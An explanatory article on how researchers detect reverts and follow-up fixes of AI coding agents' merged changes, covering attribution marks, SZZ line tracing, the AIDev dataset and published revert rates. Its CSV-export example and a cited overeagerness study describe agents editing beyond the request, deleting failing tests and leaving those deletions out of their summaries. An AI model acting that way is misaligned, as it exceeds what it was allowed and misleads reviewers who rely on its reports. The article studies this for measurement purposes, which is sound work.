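# Reverts and follow-up fixes after AI agents' code changes are merged

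## What can happen to an agent's change after it is merged?

AI coding agents are programs built on large language models that edit a software project's code in response to requests in ordinary language. Many projects now accept changes written by agents. Projects later undo, repair or overwrite some of these changes. Researchers track these events as a public sign of how well agents' work holds up in use. A few may also reveal that an agent did more than anyone had asked, which is a different problem from poor code and harder to detect.

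### How a change enters a project

A software project keeps its files in a repository. The glossary of GitHub, a website that hosts many repositories, compares a repository to a project folder that also stores every file's revision history. This history consists of commits, which are saved changes to one or more files. Each commit has a unique identifier, an author, a date and usually a short message about the change. A commit's diff is the set of lines it adds and removes.

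Programmers normally work on a branch, a parallel version of the project where they can try things without affecting the main code. When the work is ready, they open a pull request (PR), a proposed set of changes with its own discussion page. Other project members comment there, ask for changes, and accept or decline the proposal. Merging the pull request adds its changes to the main code.

Coding agents go through the same steps. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) illustrates them with a GitHub Copilot pull request. Someone assigns the agent an issue (a written task or bug report). The agent writes the code and submits a pull request with a description, a human reviewer comments, and the agent responds with another commit. People can add their own commits, so "agent change" covers any code change that repository records attribute to a coding agent, even if a person also edited it.

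The way a project merges a change affects whether later readers can tell who wrote it. GitHub's default method adds every commit to the main history. A squash merge combines them into one, and GitHub warns that the project then loses information about who wrote the original commits and when. If an agent wrote four commits and a developer corrected them in a fifth, a squash merge leaves a single commit in the main history, and readers can't tell from that commit alone who wrote each line.

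An invented example will make the rest easier to follow. A small company keeps its orders in a web application and asks an agent to add a button that exports the orders as a CSV file, a plain-text table with commas between the values. The agent adds the button and about a hundred lines of code that write the file. It also changes the default date format for the whole application, which nobody had mentioned. In the diff, where a minus sign marks a removed line and a plus sign an added one, that part looks like this:

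```diff
- DATE_FORMAT = "DD/MM/YYYY"
+ DATE_FORMAT = "YYYY-MM-DD"
```

The reviewer tries the export, finds that it works, and merges the pull request.

### What a revert does

A revert does not erase anything. In the manual of Git, the version-control program that GitHub is built around, the revert command records new commits that reverse the effect of earlier ones. Lines that the original commit added disappear from the code, and lines that it removed come back. If the company reverts the agent's change, the hundred lines of export code go, and the settings file changes back:

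```diff
- DATE_FORMAT = "YYYY-MM-DD"
+ DATE_FORMAT = "DD/MM/YYYY"
```

The original commit and the commit that undoes it both stay in the history. On GitHub, a maintainer (someone who looks after the project) can also press a button on the merged pull request to open a new one containing the reversal. According to GitHub's *Reverting a pull request*, somebody then has to merge it like any other. Git writes a standard message identifying the reverted commit, and researchers use this message, among other means, to link the revert to the original commit. The message does not include a reason. Git's manual strongly recommends adding one, but the command works without it.

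By default, the command reverses whole commits. The company can use it to restore the old date format and keep the export only if the two changes are in separate commits or somebody edits the reversal by hand.

### The possible fates of a merged change

A full revert is the easiest outcome to recognise, but a maintainer may also remove only part of what the change added. *Characterizing and identifying reverted commits* (Yan, Xia and colleagues, 2019) studied ten Java projects from the years before coding agents. It counted a commit as reverted if a later commit exactly undid its changes to at least one file, because developers sometimes begin a standard revert and then alter it before committing. By that definition, a commit that restores the date format in the settings file but leaves the export alone is a revert of the agent's change.

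A project can also leave the change in place and correct it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) defines a follow-up fix as a later pull request that revisits and corrects a merged one. A hotfix is an urgent follow-up fix, usually to software already in use. Someone may also replace the agent's lines during other work without mentioning the earlier change, whether to correct a fault or just to tidy the code.

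Some changes are reverted and then relanded, which means they are merged again, usually in corrected form. Many others are never modified after they are merged. This is weaker evidence of quality than it sounds, because code can last either because it works well or because nobody runs it.

What happens to a faulty change depends a good deal on the project's habits. LLVM, a large compiler project, reverts freely. *Document our norms around reverts* (Reames, 2021), which records the community's customs, recommends reverting first, then investigating and reapplying the corrected change, rather than "fixing forward", which means repairing the fault on top of the faulty code. Under this policy, LLVM contributors may revert one another's work as a courtesy, and a revert does not necessarily mean the author did anything wrong. A contributor can revert a change from two hours ago without discussion,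 but should not do so with one from two years ago. The same bug might therefore lead to a change being reverted and reapplied at LLVM, but to a follow-up fix in another project. Because a difference in revert counts between two projects may reflect only their habits, it is better to compare agents' changes with people's changes inside the same repository.

### Three kinds of cause

Suppose that the company's request stays the same and only the agent's work varies. In the version already described, the problem is unwanted extra behaviour, meaning that the change does something the request did not ask for and the project did not want. The export works, but the morning after the merge, the accounting software rejects every invoice because it requires the day first. A maintainer traces the problem to the settings file and either restores the one line or reverts the whole pull request and asks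 the agent to resubmit the export without the date change. If the company had liked the new date format, the change would still have been unrequested, but it would not count as unwanted extra behaviour.

Now suppose the agent leaves the date format alone but omits a row of column headings that the request also asked for, so the change has a missing part. Users open the file and cannot tell which column is which. A later pull request would probably add the headings as an ordinary follow-up fix, though a project that follows LLVM's practice might revert the agent's change first.

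A broken part is something the request asked for that the agent did incorrectly. For example, the export writes company names without quotation marks, so a customer called "Smith, Jones" is split across two columns and the values after it shift out of place. If staff already rely on the file, the company issues a hotfix, or reverts the export and relands it once somebody has corrected the code.

A revert may also have nothing to do with quality. Suppose the agent delivers the export as requested and without faults, but the company postpones the release that was to include it. The company reverts the pull request and relands it unchanged a month later.

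Developers often revert changes for reasons other than bugs. *Why are Commits Being Reverted?* (Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues, 2016) studied two commercial and four open-source projects and identified 13 common reasons for reverting. These include compilation errors and incomplete fixes, but also temporary workarounds and features that turned out to be unnecessary. Many of the reverts looked avoidable with better communication in the team. When Yan and colleagues ran a defect-tracing tool over the 3,171 reverted commits in their ten projects, it marked only 1,223 as having introduced a defect. The true number may be higher, because the tool works backwards from later bug fixes and could miss a faulty commit that a project reverted and never repaired.

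Of the three causes, only unwanted extra behaviour involves an agent going beyond its instructions. The agent that forgot the headings did less than the company asked, and the agent that mishandled the commas did the right task badly. Better testing would probably have caught the comma fault, but preventing the date-format change requires limits on what an agent may touch, or a reviewer who looks for changes that nobody requested. Yet all three faults, and the postponed release, can look the same in the history, where one commit reverses another under a standard message. Sometimes a maintainer records the reason. Yan and colleagues quote a message from Hadoop, a data-processing project, whose author reverted a merge because it "added other unintended changes in addition". That nearly describes the date-format case, and it predates coding agents, so people evidently make this kind of mistake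 too.

Real changes also mix the causes. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) gives a worked example in which a user asks for a fix to a date-parsing bug and restricts the agent to the parser. The agent fixes the bug but also reformats the file, renames three internal functions, deletes two failing tests and alters the configuration of the whole team's automated checks. Its closing summary mentions the tidying but not the deleted tests, so a reviewer who relied on the summary would not know about them. Reverting the whole change would also remove the requested fix.

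An unrequested addition can also look like a bug. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a test task based on Astropy, an astronomy library, in which the agent had to add one argument to a function that writes tables. An agent working alone did this in 24 lines and passed the tests. In another setup, an AI reviewer and an AI critic questioned the agent's plan, and the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a certain method separately. The agent then wrote 32 lines, which added that method and removed an existing variable, and the patch failed. If a project had merged it, a maintainer would have seen a feature that did not work and might well have classed the problem as a bug rather than an unrequested change.

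Tests also don't show which edits a task needed. Any test that exports a date to CSV will run the new date-format line, but the export would work just as well with the old one. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) distinguishes code that tests execute from code that the task requires, and measures necessity by removing edits from a patch.

### The AIDev dataset

Most studies of what happens to agents' changes use the same collection of pull requests, AIDev. Li and colleagues gathered 932,791 pull requests by five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) from 116,211 repositories, with a cut-off date of 1 August 2025. For closer study, they prepared a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks for projects they like). This subset covers 24 December 2024 to 30 July 2025, according to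 *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026). Some papers report smaller totals because they use the first release, which *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced. That release had 456,535 pull requests and a stricter threshold of 500 stars for popular projects.

The five agents are very unevenly represented. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports that the subset contains 21,799 pull requests from Codex, 4,970 from Copilot, 4,827 from Devin, 1,541 from Cursor and 459 from Claude Code. Nearly two thirds of the subset therefore comes from the first eleven weeks after OpenAI released Codex on 16 May 2025, and averages across agents in AIDev largely reflect that early period of Codex.

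Pull requests also give only a partial view of who uses which agent. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched the commits of more than 180 million repositories and found an almost entirely different population. Codex hardly appeared, while Claude Code had 850,157 commits in an October 2025 snapshot. Many agents work under the developer's own name and leave no trace, so the roughly 6,600 pull requests that AIDev presents as human work may include unrecorded AI help. This also weakens the comparison with human work.

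AIDev is now old by the standards of the field. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites GitHub's report that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. At that rate, they open as many in two days as AIDev contains. Recent studies still use data from the same period as AIDev. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), published in October 2026, takes its pull requests from AIDev, and the merges that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues analysed in September 2026 are from the same months of 2024 and 2025. Results from AIDev describe the agents of 2025 and cannot show whether later models need more or less correction.

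AIDev records a pull request's comments, reviews, commits and timeline, but the tables that Li and colleagues describe don't record what happened to the code afterwards. Li and colleagues list which agent pull requests persist without a revert or a hotfix as a question for other researchers. Answering it requires searching the later commits in the repositories.

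## How is a revert or fix traced back to an agent's change?

To trace a revert or fix back to an agent, researchers first have to establish that the merged change came from an agent, and then that the later commit undid or repaired that change. For both steps they rely on records that exist for other purposes, such as branch names and commit messages. These records differ between agents and between kinds of fault, so a study's method partly determines which agents and faults it can count.

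### Marks that agents leave

Coding agents leave three main marks. Devin opens pull requests from its own bot account. Codex and Cursor put their work on branches whose names start with `codex/` or `cursor/`. Claude Code by default adds the co-author line `Co-authored-by: Claude` to the end of a commit message. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) lists all three among the signals in AIDev.

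Suppose Codex wrote the CSV export from the earlier example, and a developer opened pull request 212 under their own account from the branch `codex/csv-export`. The branch name is then the only public sign that an agent was involved.

No single marker identifies every agent's changes. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) found a co-author line on 95.7% of Devin's pull requests, 89.8% of Copilot's, 84.6% of Cursor's and 78.4% of Claude Code's, but on only 3.3% of those from Jules, Google's agent, and 1.2% of Codex's. Comparing pull requests with and without the line therefore partly compares different agents, which can distort the results. Projects merged 55.6% of the pull requests that had the line and 77.5% of those that lacked it. Codex accounts for this gap, because its pull requests rarely have the line and projects merge most of them. When Codex is excluded,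 the merge rate is 23.7 percentage points higher for pull requests with the line.

Combining the marks identifies more of the agents' pull requests. *Rise of the Overnight Agents* (Gupta, 2026) used data from Greptile, a code-review company Gupta co-founded. Fewer than 1% of the pull requests had a bot author, but nearly 20% of those from March 2026 had a co-author line from an agent, and about 32,000 more that month came from `codex/` branches. A search for bot accounts alone would have classed almost all of these as human work.

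Some agent changes have no mark. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers can turn off the co-author line and that some projects' instruction files tell the agent never to sign a commit. An instruction file such as CLAUDE.md is a sign that a project has set up an agent, but it doesn't show which changes the agent wrote. More than 40% of the projects with some trace of an agent had no trace in their commits.

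False matches are a smaller problem. When Khosravani and Mockus checked samples by hand, every bot-account match was correct. In their April 2026 data, 90.5% of the matches on signatures in commit messages were correct. So were 86.8% of the matches on author names, such as those ending in "(aider)" for the agent Aider. A search for authors named Claude also returned human developers with that name.

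### Pull requests and commits show different agents

The choice between searching pull requests and searching commits has a larger effect than the choice of mark. The table sets AIDev's pull requests beside the October 2025 commit counts from the census by Khosravani and Mockus:

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in the census |
|---|---:|---:|
| Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
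| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Khosravani and Mockus attribute this to how each agent delivers its work. Codex and Cursor run in the cloud and submit pull requests, and squash merges then erase the agent's marks from the commit history. Claude Code and Devin commit directly and sign their commits. Codex may leave few marks to erase, since Takerngsaksiri and colleagues note that it does not sign its commits.

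After a squash merge, the company's main branch might contain a single commit by the developer with the message "Add CSV export (#212)". Anyone who reads only the commits will count it as human work, and will count any later revert of it as a revert of human work. Someone who starts from the pull request will see the `codex/` branch and can use the number 212 to find the commit.

Each source misses many of the repositories that the other finds. For the months that AIDev spans, the commit search found Claude Code in 7,102 repositories, and AIDev missed 79% of them. The commit search found Codex in only 37 of the 84,704 repositories where AIDev recorded it. Searching commits for just one mark, Claude Code's bot account, returns 28,154 commits, or 3.3% of the total found using all the marks.

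The two sources also show different kinds of work. For Devin, which appears often in both, new features made up 45% of classifiable pull requests but 21% of direct commits, while fixes made up 27% and 46%. A revert rate from one source therefore reflects the tasks people give an agent that way, as well as the agent itself. The census's revert ratios, for example, cover Claude Code, Aider and OpenHands, which commit directly, but not Codex.

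### Who wrote the code in an agent's pull request?

A correct mark proves only that an agent took part. Rahman and colleagues randomly sampled 325 of 2,092 merged agent pull requests in AIDev to find out how much the agents had written. One author read the commits in each and judged who had made the substantive changes, ignoring trivial edits such as whitespace. A second person independently judged 100 of the pull requests, and the two agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.85).

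The agent made every substantive change in 218 pull requests (67.1%) and shared the work with a person in 71 (21.8%), so it did substantive work in 88.9% of the sample. People did all the substantive work in 20 (6.2%), and the remaining 16 (4.9%) were unclear. The marks were more reliable for Devin than for the other agents. Among the audited pull requests kept for the main analysis, Devin did substantive work in 98.4%, compared with 82.8% for Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code together.

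An error of this size is probably tolerable in averages over thousands of pull requests, but it is more serious when we want to know whether an agent added something nobody requested. Suppose Codex wrote only the export, and a developer changed the date format in a second commit on the same branch before merging. The pull request is still classified as an agent change, so a later revert of the date format would count against the agent even though the developer made that change. Someone has to read the pull request's individual commits to rule this out.

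Researchers also need to identify the commit that brought the pull request into the main code, because they link every later event to it. Rahman and colleagues compare the merge time that GitHub records with the history of the main branch, and settle ties using the pull request number in the commit message. This also works for squash merges, but they could not locate the commit for 359 of 4,607 merged pull requests by agents and people.

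### Linking a revert to the change it undid

Suppose that pull request 212 entered the main history as a commit whose identifier, or hash, is 4f2a91c (real hashes are longer). If a maintainer runs Git's revert command on it, the new commit has this message:

```text
Revert "Add CSV export (#212)"

This reverts commit 4f2a91c.
```

Searching commit messages for such hashes is the most direct way to link a revert to its target. But if the maintainer edits the reversal before committing so that it restores only the date format, the message may stay the same. The search would then record a full revert even though the export is still there.

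A revert's branch name can also link it to the agent's change. According to Gupta, GitHub's revert button creates a branch named with the word "revert", the original pull request's number and its branch name. Here that would be `revert-212-codex/csv-export`, which identifies both the pull request and the agent. Reverting from the command line does not create such a name.

Keyword searches are looser. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) took the file each pull request changed most, collected the commits that touched it in the 90 days after the merge, and flagged those with revert-style messages. In the example, that file is the one with the hundred lines of export code, so the search would miss a commit called "Revert date format" that edits only the settings file. It would also flag a commit that reverts somebody else's edit to the export file, which could be excluded only by checking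 what it reverted. Kraishan acknowledges that the method also misses silent rewrites.

The last approach compares the diffs and ignores the commit message. Wen, Nagy and colleagues (2021) used it alongside a message search in *Quick remedy commits and their impact on mining software repositories*. They count a commit as a full revert when it adds exactly the lines that the previous commit deleted and deletes exactly the lines that it added, in the same files. If the commit reverses only some of those lines, they count it as a partial revert. They found 5,083 full and 958 partial reverts in 100 Java projects. They acknowledge that these totals are too low, because they compared each commit only with the one immediately before it. Wen, Nagy and colleagues would have missed the next morning's repair of the export if another commit had come between the merge and the repair.

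The following table applies the four methods to the example, assuming that the diff comparison looks at all earlier commits.

| What the company does | Hash in message | Branch name | Word "revert" in message | Reversed diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the revert command on the whole change | Linked | Missed | Found, target needs checking | Linked |
| Presses GitHub's revert button | Depends on the final message | Linked | Found, target needs checking | Linked |
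| Types the old date format back in, with the message "Restore day-first dates" | Missed | Missed | Missed | Linked as a partial revert |
| Undoes three pull requests in one commit, "Back out export work" | Missed, unless somebody lists the hashes | Missed | Missed | Missed, because the combined diff mirrors no single change |
| Reverts the revert a month later | Linked to the revert, not to 212 | Contains both numbers if someone used the button | Found as a second revert | Linked to the revert, not to 212 |

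Of the four methods, only the diff comparison detects a change undone by hand, but it needs an exact match. If the maintainer had typed `DD-MM-YYYY` instead of the original `DD/MM/YYYY`, it would have missed the revert too.

Reverts of reverts need separate treatment. Wen and colleagues saw developers revert the same change back and forth within a few commits. One revert removes a change and a second restores it, so one has to follow the whole chain to find out whether the change is still in the code. Counting revert messages would record two failures even if a company had only postponed a release.

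### Linking a fix through the files it edits

Fixes are harder to link because most projects have no standard message for them. The Linux kernel is an exception, as its developers have labelled fixes with the hash of the commit that caused the bug since October 2013. Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023) collected 76,046 pairs of fixes and bug-causing commits from the kernel in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*. In other projects, researchers must first identify a fix and then work out which commit caused the bug.

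Researchers usually recognise fixes by keywords in commit messages. In a sample of 288 commits, 91% of those that Khosravani and Mockus labelled as fixes by keyword were fixes, and the keywords found 82% of all fixes in the sample. Reverts can cause errors because the standard revert message quotes the title of the reverted commit. Wen and colleagues give an example from Hadoop in which a developer reverted a commit called "Fix synchronization issues", so a keyword search counts two bug fixes when the code contains none. Keywords can also match inside longer words. Rahman and colleagues found that the keyword "auth" matches "Co-authored-by", so the line agents use to sign their work created a spurious difference between agent and human code.

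The simplest way to connect a fix to its cause is to look for later edits to the same file. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) summarises how several studies do this. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues look for later pull requests that, within 30 days, edit a file from the agent's pull request, and then verify which ones are fixes. Gupta counts a file as reworked if a different author modifies it in another pull request within seven days. Gupta excludes edits by the same author because developers often split one piece of work across several pull requests.

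If the agent forgot the column headings, the pull request that adds them will edit the export file, so a search for pull requests that edit the same files will find it. The search will also return a pull request that only adds a new column a customer requested. Gupta's rule would miss the headings fix if the same developer opened both it and pull request 212.

A fix may also be in a different file from the fault. Suppose the company keeps the new date format and changes its invoice code to convert the dates. That repairs the damage from the agent's change without touching any file in pull request 212. In the Linux data, Lyu and colleagues found that over 13% of bug-causing commits shared no file with the fix. One of their examples closely resembles the date format case. A developer changed a constant that several files used, so each file needed a unit conversion, but the developer missed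 one of the files.

Khosravani and Mockus use file adjacency. For each bug fix by a person, they take the last earlier commit to the same file and check whether an agent wrote it. This is fast enough for millions of fixes, but any small edit between the agent's change and the fix can lead to the wrong commit. If the agent's export is merged on Monday, a developer corrects a spelling mistake in the file on Tuesday, and another developer repairs the comma fault on Wednesday, the method traces the fix to the spelling correction.

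Khosravani and Mockus checked file adjacency against line-level tracing on 357 pairs of fixes and files, and the two methods agreed in 99% of cases on whether an agent or a person had caused the bug. But line-level tracing pointed to an agent in only 1.1% of cases, so attributing every case to a person would have agreed with it about as often. Khosravani and Mockus regard the file adjacency results as their weakest quality evidence, because between 15% and 46% of recent commits are missing from their data and the last recorded commit to a file is often not the actual last commit.

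### Linking a fix through the lines it changes

Git's blame command shows which commit last changed each line of a file. The SZZ algorithm uses this command, or an equivalent, to trace a bug fix back to the commit that introduced the bug. It takes its name from Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. Nugroho, Hata and Matsumoto (2019), in *How Different Are Different diff Algorithms in Git?*, describe the procedure, which comes down to five steps:

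1. Find a commit that fixes a bug, for example by looking for the number of a bug report in its message.
2. Compare the code just before and just after the fix, and list the lines that the fix deleted. An altered line counts as one deletion and one addition.
3. Run blame on the version before the fix to find the commit that last changed each of these lines.
4. Discard any commit that is too recent to have caused the bug, such as one made after somebody reported it.
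5. Report the remaining commits as the ones that introduced the bug.

A study of agents then adds a check of whether any of these commits belongs to an agent's pull request. For the comma fault, the fix might look like this:

```diff
- row.append(customer.name)
+ row.append(quote(customer.name))
```

The fix deletes the first line, which blame traces to commit 4f2a91c, and the pull request number leads to Codex. SZZ can trace the date format in the same way, because the repair deletes the line that contains `"YYYY-MM-DD"`. This works whether the maintainer used the revert command or retyped the old format, as long as the repair passes step 1 as a bug fix. SZZ traces each deleted line separately, so it can also handle one commit that undoes three pull requests.

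Reverting and relanding an agent's change can make it harder to trace. When the company restores the export by reverting the revert, Git treats the restored lines as new and attributes them to the relanding commit. If a bug then turns up in the export, `git blame` will show the maintainer's relanding commit instead of the agent's original one.

### Why omissions are harder to trace than additions

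SZZ has a well-known limit that matters a great deal for agents. Suppose the fault is the missing row of headings. The fix only adds a line:

```diff
+ write_row(["Order", "Date", "Customer"])
```

When a fix only adds lines, step 2 finds no deleted lines and step 3 has nothing to trace. *PR-SZZ* (2022) explains that an added line has no predecessor in the history. Lyu and colleagues found that about 17.5% of bug fixes in the Linux kernel delete no lines. Rezk and colleagues had earlier reported a median of 7.64% for 14 Apache projects.

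This limit remains even with better software. *SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) tested four SZZ tools, in nine configurations, on 279 small artificial project histories built so that the cause of every bug was known. In the 14 histories where the fix only adds code, no configuration identified any commit.

SZZ can therefore trace a fix that removes an unwanted date format, but not one that only adds forgotten headings. A study that used SZZ alone to find faults in agents' changes would undercount missing parts and overstate the share of faults that are unwanted extra behaviour. The size of this bias is hard to estimate, because many fixes for a missing part also change an existing line, which SZZ can trace.

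The limit can also hide an unwanted extra if the extra was a deletion. In the earlier case where an agent removed two failing tests it had no permission to touch, the repair would restore the tests and so only add lines. Step 3 also can't identify a commit that only deletes code, because none of its lines remain for blame to find. Lyu and colleagues counted 585 such commits among 79,649 that had caused bugs in Linux, so this may be rare. But that figure comes from a single project, and most of the period it covers predates coding agents.

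*Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (2021) suggests a partial remedy, which is to trace existing lines related to the added ones, such as lines that use the same variable. This would work for the missing headings, since Codex wrote the surrounding export code. It would fail if a person had written the export years ago and the company had asked Codex only to add headings and a total, but Codex forgot the headings. Tracing the surrounding lines would then lead to the person.

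Following lines forward in time also misses fixes that only add lines. Rahman and colleagues start from each line that a merged pull request added and run blame in reverse to find the last commit in which the line still exists. They take the next commit to that file as the one that modified or deleted the line. Because this method needs no keyword search, it catches silent rewrites and manual reversals, though it gives no reason for the change. But adding the headings modifies none of the agent's lines, so all of them would count as undisturbed.

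### How often line tracing goes wrong

The Linux labels can be used to test SZZ directly because developers recorded which commit caused each bug. Lyu and colleagues ran six versions of SZZ on these data. For every version, precision (the share of reported commits that were correct) and recall (the share of true causes that SZZ found) were between 0.40 and 0.60. *AgenticSZZ* (2026) reports that blame leads directly to 57.2% of the commits that introduced a bug and that another 28.0% require a longer search through the history. In 14.1% of its cases, blame could not be applied to the fix.

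Some errors arise because the fix also contains unrelated edits. The developer-informed study from 2021 describes fixes in which the added lines repaired the bug and the deleted lines were unrelated to it. SZZ traces the deleted lines, so it identifies the wrong commit as the source of the bug. If such errors affect agents' and people's changes equally, they will tend to obscure any difference between the two groups rather than create one. SZZ's inability to trace added lines is a bigger problem for a study of causes, because it affects some kinds of fault much more than others.

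The result also depends on how Git computes the diff. Git infers which lines a programmer deleted by matching the lines of the old and new versions, and there is often more than one valid way to match them. The default algorithm, Myers, sometimes matches unrelated blank lines or brackets. An alternative, Histogram, starts by matching lines that occur rarely, such as the first line of a function. The two algorithms can therefore identify different lines as deleted by the same fix.

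Nugroho and colleagues ran SZZ on ten Apache projects with both the Myers and Histogram diff algorithms. Switching only the algorithm changed which lines SZZ traced in an average of 9.7% of bug-fixing commits, with a range of 6.0% to 13.3% across projects. They also compared a sample of files by hand and preferred Histogram's diff for 62.6% of the code files and Myers's for 16.9%.

Blame also credits a whole line to whoever changed it last, so if a developer renames `customer` to `client` in a line the agent wrote, the whole line is credited to the developer. Token-level blame avoids this by splitting each line into its smallest meaningful pieces, such as names and brackets, and tracing each one separately. *An Empirical Study of Token-based Micro Commits* (2024) describes cregit, a tool that does this. In their study of measurement choices, Rahman and colleagues cite evidence that line-level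 blame attributes code to the wrong commit more often than token-level blame does.

Token-level blame is not always better than line-level blame for tracing bugs. In tests by Higo and colleagues, it gave the right answer in 164 of the 279 histories, against 156 for line-level blame with the same version of SZZ. It succeeded in 31 histories where line-level blame failed, and failed in 23 where line-level blame succeeded. The histories are artificial, so these counts do not show how the two methods would compare on real projects. Token-level blame sometimes fails because the fix only adds tokens, which leaves no deleted token to trace. In one history, the fix changes `return locked;` to `return !locked;`. Line-level blame can trace the old line because it counts as deleted, but the only change at the token level is an added exclamation mark. The fix for the comma fault also only adds tokens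 (`quote` and a pair of brackets), so line-level blame traces the fault to Codex and token-level blame finds nothing.

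## How often are merged agent changes reverted?

Published revert rates for agents' changes range from about 1 in 800 to about 1 in 7. Most of this spread comes from how researchers count reverts, since their rates for people's changes also differ by a factor of about 40. Comparing agents with people within each study is therefore more informative than looking at the absolute rates. In the two studies that compare the most agents, projects reverted Codex's changes about half as often as people's and Devin's about 1.3 times as often. Claude Code and Cursor were in between.

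The table gives the rates as reverts per 1,000 changes, with two studies from before coding agents at the bottom.

| Study | Changes | What counts as a revert | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Gupta | Pull requests merged by Greptile's customers, 15 March to 14 April 2026 | A reversal through GitHub's revert button | 2.72 | Codex 1.19, Claude 1.80, Cursor 3.41, Devin 3.50 |
| Kraishan | Merged pull requests in AIDev, December 2024 to July 2025 | A revert-style message on any commit to the most-changed file within 90 days | 115 | Codex 61, Claude Code 105, Cursor 114, Copilot 125, Devin 145 |
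| Khosravani and Mockus | Commits in projects that use Claude Code | Not stated | 16 | Claude Code 11 |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Commits in projects that use Aider | Not stated | 9.0 | Aider 1.7 |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Commits in projects that use OpenHands | Not stated | 10.3 | OpenHands 13.8 |
| Yan and colleagues | 125,241 commits in ten Java projects, up to June 2017 | A standard revert message, or the exact reversal of at least one file | 25.3 | None |
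| Shimagaki and colleagues | Commits in six projects, published in 2016 | A standard revert message | 10 to 50 | None |

### Reverts among Greptile's customers

Greptile sells AI agents that review and test pull requests, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge agent-written code. Gupta expected agents' pull requests to look noticeably worse than people's but concluded that they did not.

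The data cover 918,263 merged pull requests, but reverts through GitHub's button are so rare that the rates for some agents rest on very few events. Codex's rate works out to about 31 reverts, compared with about 71 if its pull requests had been reverted at the human rate. The equivalent figures are about 358 and 541 for Claude, 25 and 20 for Cursor's background agents (the ones that open pull requests on their own), and 39 and 30 for Devin. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gaps for Codex and Claude, but it could easily explain Cursor's five extra reverts and Devin's nine. Greptile's *Agent leaderboard* (2026), a dashboard that the company says it updates monthly, gives the same rates in its April 2026 edition.

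Agents' revert rates might be low because developers give them easier work. To test this, Gupta looked at developers who had opened at least three agent pull requests and at least three of their own in April 2026. The agents' pull requests were slightly larger, with a median of 171 changed lines against 143, and both groups had a median of four changed files. Gupta took this as evidence against the idea, but size is only a rough guide to difficulty. In the CSV export example, the one line that changes the date format is riskier than the hundred lines that write the file.

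Among these developers, the difference in revert rates between agents' pull requests and the developers' own depended on how many files were changed. For one file, the rate was 3.36 per 1,000 for agents and 2.99 for the developers' own work. For two or three files, the rates were almost equal, at 3.02 and 2.99. Agents had lower rates on larger changes, with 2.38 against 2.88 for four to ten files and 2.57 against 3.57 for more than ten.

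The four agents together average 1.86 reverts per 1,000 overall, but the rate for agents never falls below 2.38 in the same-developer comparison, even though the two periods overlap. Gupta doesn't explain the difference. Developers who do part of their work without agents may be quicker to revert, in which case some of the agents' overall advantage would come from who uses them and not from the code.

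Because reverts are so rare, Gupta also measured churn, defined as the share of files that a different author edited again within seven days. It was 5.7% for Codex, 8.1% for Claude, 8.8% for Cursor, 10.0% for people and 13.5% for Devin. As with reverts, Codex and Devin are at opposite ends, but Cursor is now below the human rate instead of above it. The measure covers only files that Greptile had commented on, which came from about 40% of merged pull requests. It also depends on team size, because a developer who works alone with an agent has no colleague to edit the file, so churn would be zero however bad the code was.

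### Reverts in popular public projects

Kraishan followed 26,283 merged pull requests from AIDev for 90 days each. The revert rate was 11.5% for people, 6.1% for Codex and 14.5% for Devin. The rates for Copilot (12.5%), Cursor (11.4%) and Claude Code (10.5%) were statistically indistinguishable from the rate for people. The Claude Code figure comes from only 267 pull requests, so its true rate could be anywhere from clearly lower to clearly higher than the rate for people.

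Kraishan reports the comparisons as odds ratios. The odds of a revert are the number of changes with a revert divided by the number without one, and the odds ratio divides an agent's odds by people's. The odds ratio is 0.50 for Codex (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57) and 1.31 for Devin (1.11 to 1.54). Dividing each agent's revert percentage by people's gives similar results, 0.53 for Codex and 1.26 for Devin.

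These intervals are probably too narrow because the calculation can count one revert several times. If five pull requests each changed the same file more than any other, a single later revert in that file would count against all five, as if it were five separate events.

The comparison is also looser than the paper's phrase "matched human baseline" suggests. The human pull requests come from 810 repositories where agents also opened pull requests, but the agents' rates include work from other repositories. Only 9,750 of the 33,596 agent pull requests in the dataset come from those 810. Projects differ widely in how often they revert changes. In the ten projects that Yan and colleagues studied, which involved no coding agents, the share of reverted commits ranged from 1.21% in Jenkins to 4.66% in HBase. If Codex's users tend to work in projects that revert less, this variation could easily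 produce a twofold difference between Codex and people.

Devin's revert rate is also less certain because Kraishan's analysis leaves out 410 of its 2,595 merged pull requests (16%), compared with about 1% of the human ones. Kraishan could not retrieve some pull requests because they or their repositories had disappeared from GitHub. If the missing projects reverted changes more or less often than the others, Devin's true rate would be different.

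### Why the levels differ about fortyfold

The two methods also give very different revert rates for people's changes, 2.72 per 1,000 in Gupta's data and 115 per 1,000 in Kraishan's. This 42-fold gap is similar to the gaps for Codex (51-fold) and Devin (41-fold), so it can't be due to anything peculiar to agents. It is also hard to believe that popular public projects really undo 40 times as much of their developers' work as Greptile's customers do.

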